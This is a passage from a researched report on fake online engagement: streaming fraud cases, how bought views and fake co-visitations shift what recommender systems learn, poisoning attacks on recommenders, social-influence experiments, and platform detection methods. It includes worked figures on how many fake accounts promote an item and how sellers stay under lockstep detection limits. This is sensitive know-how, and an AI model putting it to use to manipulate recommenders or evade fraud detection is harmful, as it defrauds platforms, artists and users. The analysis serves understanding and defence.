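Smith pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. On 6 October, Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years, Cooke reported in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026). Smith also has to forfeit $8,091,843.64.

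Smith's forfeiture of $8.09 million allows a rough estimate of how many fake streams went undetected, because a platform has no reason to pay for a stream it recognises as fake. The sum would cover about 1.6 billion streams at half a cent each, or 2.7 billion at the 0.3 cents implied by Smith's later totals. Either way, one person got well over a billion fake streams past several large companies. The amount of money is also uncertain, since the indictment alleged more than $10 million and Smith had boasted of $12 million.

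The case can't show how many similar operators exist. According to Cooke, Smith's conviction is the first in the US for streaming fraud, and people who get caught may operate on a larger scale or be more careless than those who don't. The Danish man earned about $290,000, far less than Smith. An appeal court raised his sentence from 18 months to 24 after finding more extensive fraud.

### The ranges these figures support

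The error rates in the table above are consistent with a true share of fake streams on Deezer between 7% and 32%. The lower end is better supported because it is close to the 8% Deezer measured. The true share could be below 7% only if Deezer wrongly flagged many genuine streams, and the artists affected would have reason to complain because Deezer withholds royalties on flagged streams. There is no comparable limit at the upper end. If Deezer caught only a tenth of fakes, the true share would be 80%, which is hard to believe, but the 8% figure alone does not rule it out.

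These numbers do not carry over to other platforms. A YouTube view or a TikTok like has a different price, is checked differently and brings the buyer a different benefit. Fraudsters presumably also prefer platforms that pay well and check little, so a platform that publishes its fraud figures may not be typical.

Platforms may also disagree about what counts as fake. One distributor that Smith used bans artificial plays "by human or non-human means", which covers paid workers as well as bots. A service that looked only for automation would report a lower share of fake plays from the same log.

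For a single item, the share can be anywhere from zero to nearly 100%, whatever the platform's average.

The most useful missing number is the share of fakes that each platform catches. A platform could estimate it by planting its own fake activity and seeing how much its detector finds. If it published that rate, its false-alarm rate and the share of all activity that it flags as fake, outsiders could calculate the true share of fake activity for the kinds it had planted. They still wouldn't know the share for kinds that nobody has thought to plant.

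## How a fabricated view changes what a recommender learns

The effect of a fake view depends on what the recommender computes from it. The same 500 fake accounts can make a video rank above competing videos under one method but leave it far below them under another. If the accounts watch nothing else, they can even make the video less likely to appear next to popular ones.

### Popularity ranking

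The simplest recommender sorts items by number of views and shows everyone the same list. A fake view adds one to the count, just as a real view does. Buying 500 fake views takes a video from 50 views to 550, above every video with fewer than 550. To pass a video with 100,000 views, the same video would need 99,951 fake views, which would cost about $670 at the price Surfshark found.

### Similarity between items

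Lists such as "people who watched this also watched" need a measure of how closely two items are related. The number of people who viewed both is a start, but very popular items share viewers with almost everything. Cosine similarity corrects for this by dividing by the size of both audiences:

similarity = co-views ÷ √(nᵢ × nⱼ)

Here nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of people who viewed items i and j. The result is 1 if exactly the same people viewed both items and 0 if nobody viewed both.

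Suppose a popular video has 100,000 viewers. A target video, which somebody wants to promote, has 50 viewers, 5 of whom also watched the popular video. A genuinely related video has 10,000 viewers, 2,000 of whom watched the popular one. The table shows how similar the target and related videos are to the popular one before and after 500 fake accounts arrive.

| Video | Viewers | Shared with the popular video | Similarity |
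|---|---|---|---|
| Related video | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.063 |
| Target, before | 50 | 5 | 0.002 |
| Target, after 500 fakes watch both videos | 550 | 505 | 0.068 |
| Target, after 500 fakes watch only the target | 550 | 5 | 0.0007 |
| A target with 10,000 genuine viewers, after 500 fakes watch both | 10,500 | 505 | 0.016 |

When the fake accounts watch both the popular video and the target, the target overtakes the related video. The fake accounts make up 0.5% of the popular video's viewers but 91% of the target's. The method is sensitive to them because the target has few other viewers, and the same 500 accounts have much less effect on a target that already has 10,000 viewers.

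The size of the popular video's audience doesn't affect the order of its list, because it divides every score equally. The number of fake accounts the target needs depends on the scores of the competing videos. In this example, 436 are enough to overtake the related video. If that video instead had 100,000 viewers and shared 20,000 of them with the popular video, the target would need about 4,040 fake accounts.

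Ordinary bought views have the opposite effect. If the accounts watch only the target video, its similarity to the popular video falls by about two thirds, because its audience grows while the number of viewers the two videos share stays the same. The buyer's video can therefore climb a popularity chart while dropping out of the lists beside popular videos.

Because sellers reuse their accounts, bought views can also link items that have nothing in common. If the same 500 accounts view two customers' videos, and each video has 50 genuine viewers who didn't watch the other, the similarity between the two videos is 0.91.

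### Co-visitation attacks and coattails

Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, designed an attack that exploits this weakness. A co-visitation occurs when one visitor views two items. The attacker can inject only a limited number of fake co-visitations, and must choose which items to pair with the target, and how often, to raise the probability that a random visitor sees it. The researchers expressed this choice as a linear optimisation problem and tested the solutions on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. The same method can make a competitor's item less likely to be seen by pushing it out of other items' recommendation lists.

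For YouTube, Yang and colleagues describe a correction that uses the product nᵢ × nⱼ without the square root, which favours small items even more. In the example above, seven fake accounts would then be enough for the target to overtake the related video. Such a system also needs a popularity threshold, a minimum number of views an item must have to appear in a list. With a threshold of 1,000 views, those seven accounts would not be enough to make the target appear.

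The attacker has to guess more when the platform publishes less. YouTube showed exact view counts, while Amazon and eBay did not show how many people had viewed an item. Yang and colleagues propose, as one countermeasure, rounding public counts so that a video with 3,827 views shows "3500+".

Fraudsters on the Chinese shopping site Taobao were using a similar method for profit. In *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) describe the "Ride Item's Coattails" attack, in which fake clicks link a low-quality product to popular ones so that the site recommends it to the popular products' customers.

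*Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses about 3.09 million links between Taobao users and products they had clicked. Experts labelled 0.62% of the links fraudulent and 3.53% legitimate, and left the other 96% unlabelled. The overall fraud rate is therefore unknown. It is probably above 0.62%, since some of the unlabelled links must be fake too. The rate among the labelled links is 15%, but that is likely too high if the experts concentrated on suspicious accounts. The labels show that people run this attack on a working platform, but not how many more customers saw the products as a result.

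### Learned vectors

Matrix factorisation, which Hu and colleagues used for television programmes, learns a vector, or list of numbers, for each user and each item.

A fake account that watches the popular video looks like one of that video's fans, so training gives it a similar vector. If the account also watches the target, training moves the target's vector towards the account's vector, and so towards those of the real fans. The model then starts to predict that real fans will like the target. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2020) measured this movement and found that fake users "pull" target items towards normal users. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) uses such shifts as a sign of false ratings.

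A very simplified version shows how far the target moves. Suppose vectors contain only one number, which is 1 for everyone who watched the popular video, real or fake, and 0 for everyone else. The target's vector is then also a single number, *y*, and it equals the preference that the model predicts for every fan. With a weight of 41 for a watched video and 1 for an unwatched one, as in Hu and colleagues' formula, and without the λ term, the best fit is

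y = 41k ÷ (41k + m)

where *k* is the number of fans who watched the target and *m* the number who didn't. Before the attack, *k* is 5 and *y* is 0.002. After 500 fake accounts watch both videos, *k* is 505 and *y* is 0.17. But the related video, with 2,000 fans, scores 0.45 and stays well ahead. The target would need 1,996 fake accounts to overtake it, compared with 436 under cosine similarity.

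The two methods give different results because matrix factorisation treats each fan who never watched the target as weak evidence against it, whereas cosine similarity measures the overlap against the size of the target's own small audience. A real model learns dozens of numbers per vector, including the vectors of the fake accounts, so the exact thresholds will differ.

### Graphs and sequences

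A graph model treats users and items as points and draws a line for every view. LightGCN, a popular model of this kind, repeatedly mixes each point's vector with those of its neighbours. After two rounds, some of the popular video's vector has reached the target through each shared viewer. With *d* for the number of items a viewer has watched, the popular video's weight in the target's vector is

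(sum of 1/d over all shared viewers) ÷ √(nᵢ × nⱼ)

This is cosine similarity again, except that a viewer who has watched many things counts for less. If the five real shared viewers have each watched 40 videos, together they add 5/40, or 0.125, to the sum. If 500 fake accounts have each watched only two videos, together they add 500/2, or 250. A fake account can therefore have far more influence than a real person with a long history, although training also adjusts the vectors that the mixing starts with.

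Sequence models predict a user's next choice from their recent ones, so the order of fake views also matters. The simplest version counts what people watch straight after the popular video. If every viewer watches something next, and all the shared viewers go straight to the other video, the target's share after the attack is 505 out of 100,500, or 0.5%. The related video's share is about 2%, so it stays ahead here too. Neural sequence models also learn from earlier items and similar histories, so their predictions depend on more than this count. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) studies attacks on this type of recommender.

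### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Early attacks used hand-written rules, such as having each fake user click the target and some random items. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) describes how researchers then began to calculate fake profiles for particular types of recommender. The calculation has two levels. Let R be the table of real behaviour, F the fake rows and θ the numbers that the model learns. The attacker wants to

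choose F to maximise the target's exposure to real users under θ*

where θ* = the θ that best fits R and F together

The attacker can add only a limited number of fake users, and each can interact with only a limited number of items. The attacker also has to predict how training on these fake interactions will change the platform's recommender.

There are too many possible attacks to try them all. One of the datasets in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* has 6,014 users and 3,232 films. If 60 fake users each choose 38 films, the paper's formula for the number of possible attacks gives a figure about 8,000 digits long. Attackers in these studies instead train a stand-in model on whatever data they have and calculate how small changes to the fake users' rows would alter the target's score. They adjust the rows, retrain the model and repeat.

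The stand-in model used to design an attack may differ from the platform's real model. In one test, an attack designed on matrix factorisation raised the targets' exposure by 32% on that model but by only 16% to 22% on three others. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* reduces this drop. At each step, it alters the stand-in in the way that most weakens the attack, then chooses fake rows that still work on the altered model.

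*Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a second goal to promotion, that of making the fake profiles hard to tell from real ones. A weight λ sets the balance between the two.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) promotes five randomly chosen items at once and counts a success when at least one of them appears in a real user's top 20. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) promotes a single item to a chosen group of users, with far fewer fake accounts. It first finds a "trigger" item that is easy to promote to that group, then has fake users interact with both the trigger and the target. This is close to the coattails attack, except that an optimiser chooses the trigger item.

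The table shows the percentage of real users who saw a target in their top 20. For *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, it gives the result of the strongest attack on each model.

| Study | Data and model | Fake accounts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* | MovieLens films, matrix factorisation | 60 (1%) | 6.14% | 8.08% |
| | MovieLens films, LightGCN | 60 (1%) | 4.17% | 6.63% |
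| | Gowalla, matrix factorisation | 131 (1%) | 1.19% | 1.63% |
| | Gowalla, LightGCN | 131 (1%) | 0.99% | 2.14% |
| Mao and colleagues | Amazon books, matrix factorisation | 10 (0.1%) | 0% | 1.14% |
| | Amazon books, matrix factorisation | 5 (0.05%) | 0% | 0.38% |
| | Steam games, matrix factorisation | 15 (0.1%) | 0% | 0.83% |

The relative gains are large, but the fake accounts reach few people. On MovieLens with LightGCN, 60 fake accounts put a target in front of about 150 more real users, or 2.5 per fake account. Mao and colleagues' results for Amazon books are all multiples of 0.0952%, which is consistent with a group of 1,050 users. If that is right, ten fake accounts reached twelve people in their best result on this dataset.

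Mao and colleagues compare their method with an earlier attack that scored zero on Amazon books with matrix factorisation. In another of their tests on the same data and model, with randomly chosen users, the earlier attack reached 0.31% and theirs reached 0.74%. Their method is still better, but the earlier one isn't always useless at this scale. Their gains on MovieLens are less convincing. Exposure before any attack was 5.36% in one comparison and 5.82% in another. A single fake account raised the 5.82% to 6.20%, which is a smaller change than the difference between the two starting points.

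The crude attacks in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* may be more relevant to purchased engagement, because sellers of views don't solve optimisation problems. When the 60 fake users clicked the targets and a random selection of other films, the targets' exposure went from 6.14% to 6.20% under matrix factorisation and from 4.17% to 4.16% under LightGCN. Both changes are well within the variation between runs. Yet the average film had only 70 positive ratings, so the fake users nearly doubled the total for a typical target. On this evidence, a large increase in an item's count may do little for its personalised recommendations if the accounts behind it have no coherent tastes.

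### How realistic the experiments are

These datasets are tiny compared with a large platform's log. The biggest in either study has about 53,000 users. Preparing the data also removed the least active users and the least popular items. Mao and colleagues set a minimum of 15 interactions for Gowalla and five for Amazon books. New items, whose contamination fraction a few fakes change the most, are therefore largely missing.

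The attackers in these studies often know a great deal. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* gives them all the real behaviour data, but not the platform's model. Of the 13 earlier attacks that Yang, Li and colleagues compared, ten needed the complete data. *Spattack* (2025) calls such assumptions often unrealistic, because platforms keep most of this information private. Mao and colleagues give the attacker only half of the dataset, but that half is still a random-looking sample of the right users and products, which a real attacker might struggle to obtain.

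None of these exposure figures comes from a platform that was trying to stop the attack. Mao and colleagues ran two detectors on their fake profiles but left out the cost of registering accounts, checks on the timing of clicks, and bot detection. They warn against reading their results as direct evidence about industrial platforms.

It is also unclear how many fake accounts an attack on a larger platform would need. The number may not grow in proportion to total users. The formula for cosine similarity doesn't include the total number of users, so 500 accounts have the same effect in that example whether the site has a million users or a billion. In the simplified matrix factorisation, the effect depends on how many fans the popular video has. Popular items tend to have larger audiences on larger platforms, so attacks there probably need more accounts. If the number did grow in proportion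 to total users, 0.05% of a billion users would be 500,000 accounts. These would cost €33,500 at the StratCom team's price of 6.7 euro cents for a YouTube account, before any removals.

### Tests on working platforms

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*, tested fake co-visitations on four live services. They paired each target item with another item whose recommendation list they wanted it to enter, and checked that the target wasn't already there. For a week, automated visitors who weren't logged in viewed both items in each pair. The table shows how many targets then appeared in these lists for all users.

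| Service | Pairs tested | Targets that entered the public list |
|---|---|---|
| 360 App Market | 50 | 41 |
| Taobao | 50 | 15 |
| YouTube | 100 | 7 |
| Yelp | 50 | 0 |

The differences between services are much larger than those between models in the offline studies. On YouTube, the attack worked mainly on the recommendation lists of less popular videos. The videos whose lists Zhang and colleagues tried to enter had 2.43 million views on average, but the seven where they succeeded averaged 75,700. This fits the similarity example if popular videos have stronger rivals in their lists. They also suspect that YouTube detected some of the fake visits.

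When the fake views came from logged-in accounts on YouTube, about 68% of the targets appeared in the lists those accounts saw. These lists were personalised, so the targets gained no new viewers. In a separate test, nine accounts liked and commented on both videos in 100 pairs, and 15 targets entered the public list. This was twice the success rate of the anonymous views, perhaps because YouTube gave more weight to actions that need an account. However, recommendation lists also change without interference, so some of these targets might have appeared anyway.

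YouTube has since adopted PLUM, and the other services will have changed too, so these success rates apply to earlier versions. They also measure whether a target entered a list, not how many people then saw or clicked it.

Real platforms also remove fakes, either before or after they affect recommendations. *Online E-Commerce Fraud* describes a detection system on Taobao that found more than 97% of the fraud in its test data. If a platform caught 97% of the 500 accounts in the similarity example before computing its lists, 15 would remain, and the target would score 0.008 instead of 0.068. StratCom found that 56% of purchased fakes on YouTube remained after four weeks. At that survival rate, the target would score 0.050, which also puts it back below the related video. But a recommender can update its lists much sooner than four weeks after the purchase.

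*Doing data science with platforms crumbs* (2022), a study of fake YouTube views, warns that promoted videos could reach larger audiences and collect real views if YouTube corrects view counts much more slowly than it recommends videos. In the similarity example, the target needs 436 new shared viewers to stay ahead of the related video, and the formula counts real and fake viewers equally. If 436 of the popular video's fans click on the target while it is in the list, it will keep its place after the platform removes every fake view.

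## Whether fake popularity attracts real attention

Fake views could attract real clicks in two ways. People may see a high view count and decide the video is worth their time. Or the platform may use the fake views in its ranking and show the video to more people, who click on it without looking at the count. Both can happen at once on a platform that displays view counts and ranks by them.

Comparing videos with and without bought views can't show whether fake popularity attracts real attention, because people who buy views may also advertise more or buy them for their best videos. A randomised experiment assigns fake popularity at random, so a later difference in real attention can be attributed to it.

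### Songs with swapped download counts

The best-known experiments used a website where people could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) compared listeners who saw how often others had downloaded each song with listeners who saw no counts. The version with weaker social influence showed the songs in a grid in no particular order, while the stronger version listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Among the 14,341 participants, stronger social influence made success more unequal and harder to predict.

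These counts were accurate, but *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) then tested false ones on 12,207 participants. The first listeners built up real download counts for 48 songs. Salganik and Watts then reversed the ranking, so that the most popular song showed the count of the least popular, the second most popular showed the count of the second least popular, and so on. Each new download after that added to the false totals.

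Most songs that the swap promoted went on to attract more downloads than they otherwise would have, and most that it demoted attracted fewer. But the ranking as a whole did not stay inverted, partly because the best songs climbed back up in the long run. Listeners also downloaded fewer songs overall when the ranking was false.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed data from a market of this kind and found that other people's choices affected which songs listeners tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after trying it. This helps to explain the recovery, since a false count can get a bad song played but doesn't make the people who play it want it. A recommender would record a success each time if it learned from plays, but not if it learned from downloads.

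In van de Rijt's account, *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, a better option can regain the lead because, although many people follow the crowd, some choose what they think is best, and their choices give others a reason to do the same. This only works if people can still find the better option. On the music site, every song stayed on the page, however low its rank, but a video that drops out of a recommendation list may be hard to find. Salganik and Watts also falsified the counts only once, whereas a buyer can keep ordering views.

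### One false vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social Influence Bias*, used a much smaller manipulation on a working news site. Of the 101,281 comments users posted over five months, they gave one false up-vote to some and one false down-vote to others, and left the rest alone. The first person to see a falsely up-voted comment was 32% more likely to up-vote it than the first person to see an untouched one. Falsely up-voted comments also had final scores 25% higher on average.

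The 32% is good evidence that the displayed score affects people directly, because it concerns a single reader's decision. The 25% is the result of everything that followed. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes how scores set the order of comments on Reddit. On a site like this, a false vote can also move a comment up the page, where more people see it.

False down-votes attracted more down-votes but also more up-votes, and *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* explains that the net effect was slightly positive and not statistically significant. Readers did not make a similar correction for false up-votes. *Meta*, a forum post on the study, quotes its finding that falsely up-voted comments received no more down-votes than the control group.

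Part of the reason is that any false vote drew attention to a comment, which led to more votes, and people on this site mostly voted up. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that attention was not the full explanation, since the share of up-votes changed even within the same groups of users. Duncan Watts, who was not involved in the study, asked in MIT News whether the positive bias was specific to this site. The herding appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, "fun" or general news.

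If the asymmetry holds elsewhere, faking praise for an item should work better than faking disapproval of a rival. But readers can correct only what they see, so they can't correct an attack that pushes a rival out of a recommendation list.

### Fake viewers in a live audience

The experiment closest to purchased engagement took place in 2016 on a Chinese live-streaming app. In *Do Larger Audiences Generate Greater Revenues Under Pay What You Want?*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2021) had the app add fake viewers to the streams of 105 randomly chosen broadcasters, but not to those of 48 others. The fake viewers were dormant accounts that never chatted or tipped. They began arriving after ten minutes, at an average of two a minute for some of the 105 broadcasters and four a minute for the rest.

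The app showed everyone the size of each audience, but it listed streams by how recently they had started. Fake viewers therefore could not improve a stream's position, and any effect had to come from people reacting to the audience size they saw.

| Group | Average fake viewers | Average real viewers | Tips per minute (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fakes | 0 | 10.0 | 0.61 |
| Two a minute | 72 | 11.9 | 1.03 |
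| Four a minute | 139 | 15.3 | 1.15 |

Real audiences grew at similar rates in all three groups during the first ten minutes. After that, they grew faster in the groups with fake viewers, and fastest in the group with the most. The averages in the table work out to one extra real viewer for every 26 to 37 fake ones. Lu and colleagues estimate one for every 50, but their calculation holds the previous minute's audience fixed, so it leaves out viewers who arrived earlier because of the fakes and stayed.

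Some of the effect may have come through the broadcasters, who could also see the larger audience and may have tried harder. Their faces were on camera for 81% and 72% of the time in the two groups with fakes, compared with 64% in the group without. However, the earlier data did not include video, so the groups may have differed in this before the experiment.

These were small streams, and a live viewer who stays for half an hour is worth more than a single view. Still, the result roughly indicates the size of a displayed count's effect, which is real but small compared with the number of fakes needed to produce it.

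### What happened to the pirate site's videos

No experiment of this kind exists for bought YouTube views. The best field evidence comes from Kuchhal and Li, who recorded daily view counts for about 150,000 of the videos that the pirate site forced on its visitors. For about 21,800 of these, they had a count from within 12 hours of first seeing the video promoted.

Most of these videos gained views in the first few days, sometimes thousands. Within a week, the typical video was losing views. Over the whole period, the median change was zero for one supplier's videos, a gain of 232 views for another's and a loss of 136 for the third's. Many videos lost every view they had at the first count. A few grew a great deal, which could mean they found a real audience or that YouTube missed the fakes.

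YouTube seldom removed the videos themselves. Fewer than 5% of two suppliers' videos disappeared within 50 days, and nearly 8% of the third's disappeared within ten days. Some may have disappeared for other reasons, such as copyright. Only five of the same channels' 818,000 other videos disappeared.

More than 70% of channels promoted just one video, and over 90% stopped adding new videos within ten days. Kuchhal and Li compare the service to snake oil, whose sellers survive by finding new customers because the old ones don't come back. The comparison fits the view counts, but channels may also have moved to another supplier or wanted to promote only one video.

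The study can't show how many real viewers the fake ones brought, because a public view count mixes several things:

change in count = new fake views + new real views − views removed

A video that loses 1,000 fake views and gains 300 real ones shows a net loss of 700, so it looks like a failure. View counts can also overstate the effect of promotion. "Despacito", then the most viewed video on YouTube, was among the promoted videos and gained 351 million views during the study, which the pirate site is very unlikely to have caused. Kuchhal and Li accept that they cannot establish cause and effect. Other researchers have found a correlation between corrected and real views on YouTube, but that doesn't establish cause and effect either.

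### The dispute over Twitch

Twitch, a live-streaming service, displays each stream's current viewer count and lets people sort streams by it. In May 2026 its chief executive, Dan Clancy, called view bots harmful to the business and announced that Twitch would temporarily cap the viewer counts of persistent offenders, according to Engadget's *Twitch has new penalties for streamers caught viewbotting, CEO says* (2026). Later that month Clancy argued that bought viewers do little for a streamer.

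Clownfish TV's *Twitch CEO claims viewbotting won't help streamers, but creators disagree* (2026) gives Clancy's figures. On the pages where people look for streams, 60% of sessions use the "recommended" order, which Clancy says view bots barely affect. Only 7% of five-minute plays come from people browsing streams in order of audience size. Clownfish TV also describes the 7% as a share of sessions, but that can't be right, because Twitch offers only two orders, so about 40% of sessions must use the other one.

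Both figures concern ranking. They don't cover people who see two streams side by side in the recommended order and pick the one with more viewers. Lu and colleagues found an effect of this kind on an app where audience size did not influence the order. If view bots attract real viewers and the recommended order responds to real viewers, the bots will also affect the order before long.

The 7% is also an average over the whole of Twitch. Established streamers presumably get most of their plays from their followers, while newcomers with no followers depend on new viewers finding them. A channel can therefore gain a lot from a route that accounts for few plays overall.

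The critics' evidence is weaker still. Reed Duchscher, whose talent agency represents some of the biggest streamers, said that buying view bots can matter more for growth than good content, according to Spilled.gg's *Night Media CEO Reed Duchscher says buying Twitch viewbots can be more important than content quality*. He argues that larger audiences get better placement and more clicks. But an agent would hear much more about streamers who succeeded after buying viewers than about those who failed. Bijan Tehrani, co-founder of the rival service Kick, dismissed Twitch's announcement as a "huge LARP", meaning a pretence, complaining that Twitch won't punish famous streamers. Neither that complaint nor the claim that bots make up 40% to 60% of top streamers' audiences shows whether bots help streamers grow.

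People keep buying viewers, but that doesn't prove that buying them leads to growth, either. In a 2025 interview reported by Insider Gaming, Clancy said that most view-botting happens on thousands of small streams, where fraudsters can use it to create "bogus revenue".

Twitch's removal of bots in August 2025 might have served as a test, since channels that lost their bots should also have lost real viewers if fake popularity attracts them. But Tubefilter warned that the available data made it hard to tell which channels had relied on bots. Twitch could settle the question by showing slightly altered viewer counts on randomly chosen streams. Outsiders can't run this experiment without the company's help, an obstacle that *Culling the Herd* (Godinho de Matos et al., 2016) describes for marketplace experiments in general.

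### How genuine clicks prolong a fake

Suppose each fake view brings *a* genuine views directly, and each genuine view leads the recommender to show the item to enough new people to bring *b* more. The first genuine views bring others, which bring others in turn. As long as *b* is below 1, the total per fake view is

g = a ÷ (1 − b)

This is the same *g* that determined earlier whether buying views pays. The live-streaming experiment suggests that *a* is about 0.03, but this value is only illustrative because live viewers differ from video views. With it, a thousand fake views bring 60 genuine ones if *b* is 0.5 and 300 if *b* is 0.9. A buyer on X needed 250 genuine views per thousand fakes to match the price of advertising. A buyer on YouTube needed 16 genuine views per fake, so *b* would have to be 0.998.

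The value of *b* depends mostly on the item. If people who see a video tend to enjoy it, their behaviour leads the recommender to show it to others, and *b* is high. A dull video has a low *b*, so its fake views attract few real ones. When *b* is above 1, the video spreads until there are no new people to reach, and the fake views only start the process. Fake views are therefore most effective for videos that could have succeeded without them, which makes it harder to prove afterwards that they had any effect.

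If the platform later deletes the thousand fake views, the 300 genuine ones remain. Even a perfect detector would keep them, because real people chose to watch, and in Hu and colleagues' terms *p* = 1 is the correct label for each. But these people chose from a list that the fake views had rearranged. The video that lost its place in that list also lost clicks, and the missing clicks count slightly against it.

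A platform can correct part of this by recording what it showed to each person and comparing clicks per showing instead of total clicks. A video that gets 300 clicks from 30,000 showings then ranks below one that gets 200 from 5,000. This removes the advantage of being shown more often, but a false displayed count can still raise the share of people who click.

### Which links experiments have shown

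| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A false count makes people more likely to try or approve of something | Randomised experiments with songs, comments and live streams |
| Fake visits can put an item in a public recommendation list | Zhang and colleagues' tests on live services, with mixed success |
| Bought views bring a YouTube video a lasting real audience | Correlation only, and mostly unfavourable to the buyer |
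| Bought viewers help a Twitch channel grow | Platform averages on one side, personal experience on the other |
| Genuine clicks won by fakes lead to further recommendations | Follows from how recommenders learn, but nobody has measured *b* for purchased views on a working platform |

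## How platforms detect fake engagement

To detect fake engagement, platforms check accounts at registration, then examine single sessions, each account's behaviour over time, and finally how accounts behave as a group. The group evidence is usually the strongest, because a seller of fake engagement has to make many accounts act on the same few items.

### Checks at registration

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tested platforms' checks on new accounts in 2025. When they registered several accounts by hand, Facebook blocked them, YouTube asked for further phone verification, and TikTok temporarily restricted registration by mobile. Bluesky did nothing to stop them. When they used a program to register accounts, Facebook and Bluesky suspended the accounts immediately, while X and Instagram usually demanded a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to distinguish people from programs. TikTok and YouTube let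 the program register without one.

Strict checks at registration don't guarantee strict enforcement later. Bluesky suspended the automated accounts immediately but removed none of the engagement the team bought. Registration checks also can't stop fake engagement from real people's accounts that malware has taken over.

### Single sessions and the base-rate problem

*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) lists several signals that Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company, uses to identify suspicious sessions. They include a phone with the manufacturer's restrictions removed, several accounts on one device, and an internet address that doesn't belong to a home. Honest users produce all of these signals too, for instance when a family shares a tablet.

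If fake events are rare, most of the events a detector flags can be genuine, even if the detector rarely makes mistakes. Suppose 1% of events are fake, and a detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine events. Out of 100,000 events, it flags 950 of the 1,000 fakes and 990 of the 99,000 genuine events, so only 49% of its 1,940 flags are correct.

The share of flags that are right is called precision. With *f* for the true share of fakes, *s* for the share of fakes caught and *e* for the share of genuine events flagged, as in the Deezer example,

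precision = f × s ÷ (f × s + (1 − f) × e)

| Share of events that are fake | Fakes caught | Genuine events flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 49% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 1% | 9% |
| 95% | 95% | 1% | 99.9% |

Catching every fake barely improves precision, while cutting false alarms by 90% nearly doubles it. The last row represents a new video with a thousand bought views and fifty genuine ones. The detector is no better there, but almost everything it flags is fake because almost all the views are fake. Methods that search for groups work largely because they find places where most of the activity is fake.

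How much precision a platform needs depends on what it does with a flag. At 49% precision, it could leave flagged events out of its training data and lose only 1% of the genuine ones. That loss may not matter unless the lost events come mostly from certain kinds of user. If the platform closed accounts at the same precision, about half of those accounts would belong to genuine users.

### An account's history

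An account's history can provide evidence that a single session doesn't. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier system that checks for sudden changes in how an account sends messages, which can mean that someone has hijacked it.

An account's age is a limited guide to whether its engagement is fake. *In a World That Counts* (Li, Martinez and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 36 accounts that posted fake YouTube comments. The most common age was between six months and a year and a half, and the oldest account was more than six years old. Posting volume was more revealing for at least one account, which was less than ten days old and had more than 253 posts.

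Platforms can also test whether a person controls a suspicious account. Facebook did this with CAPTCHAs and text messages, but Cao and colleagues found that 5% to 15% of the accounts they detected were later caught again. Either the attackers or the real owners of hijacked accounts had passed the test. Passing shows that a person was available, but it is weak evidence that the person wanted what the account clicked on.

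### Lockstep

No one can tell for certain whether a single Like on Facebook is sincere. Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *CopyCatch*, therefore looked for lockstep, meaning groups of users who Like the same Pages at around the same time. They call a group suspicious if

- it contains at least *n* users,
- all of them Liked the same *m* or more Pages, and
- for each Page, all of their Likes fell within a time window of length 2Δt.

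The window can fall at a different time for each Page. A looser version of the rule requires each user to match only a certain share of the Pages, so it can still detect an account with one missing Like.

Checking every possible group would take far too long, so CopyCatch starts from randomly chosen Likes and refines the group from there. It first keeps the Pages fixed and moves each time window to cover as many suspicious Likes as possible. Then it keeps the windows fixed and swaps in Pages that cover the same users and more of their Likes. It repeats both steps until the group stops changing.

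Beutel and colleagues illustrate the effect with limits of 20 users, five Pages and one week, which were not Facebook's real settings. Suppose a seller uses the same 1,000 accounts for every order. The first four Pages can each receive 1,000 Likes. On every later Page, a 20th Like from these accounts within the week would complete the pattern, so the seller has to stop at 19. With 100 customers, the seller can deliver 5,824 Likes in the first week instead of 100,000. A better arrangement could deliver more, but finding the best one is a version of a graph theory problem that Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951 and that was still unsolved when the paper was written.

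In February 2013, Facebook investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had caught, and found that all 22 had produced Likes by deceit. The sample is small, so the true share among all the groups caught could plausibly have been as low as 87%. Five groups used fake accounts, thirteen used malicious browser extensions, and four used other malware, stolen passwords or trickery, so most used real people's accounts. Facebook blocked the accounts it caught from Liking Pages for a month and deleted some of their Likes from the previous month, so some of the people it penalised were victims.

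### From Likes to other actions

A user can Like a Page only once but can log in or upload photos many times, which CopyCatch can't handle efficiently. Cao and colleagues built SynchroTrap for such actions. Two actions match if they involve the same target or the same internet address and occur within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts is

matched actions ÷ all distinct actions by either account

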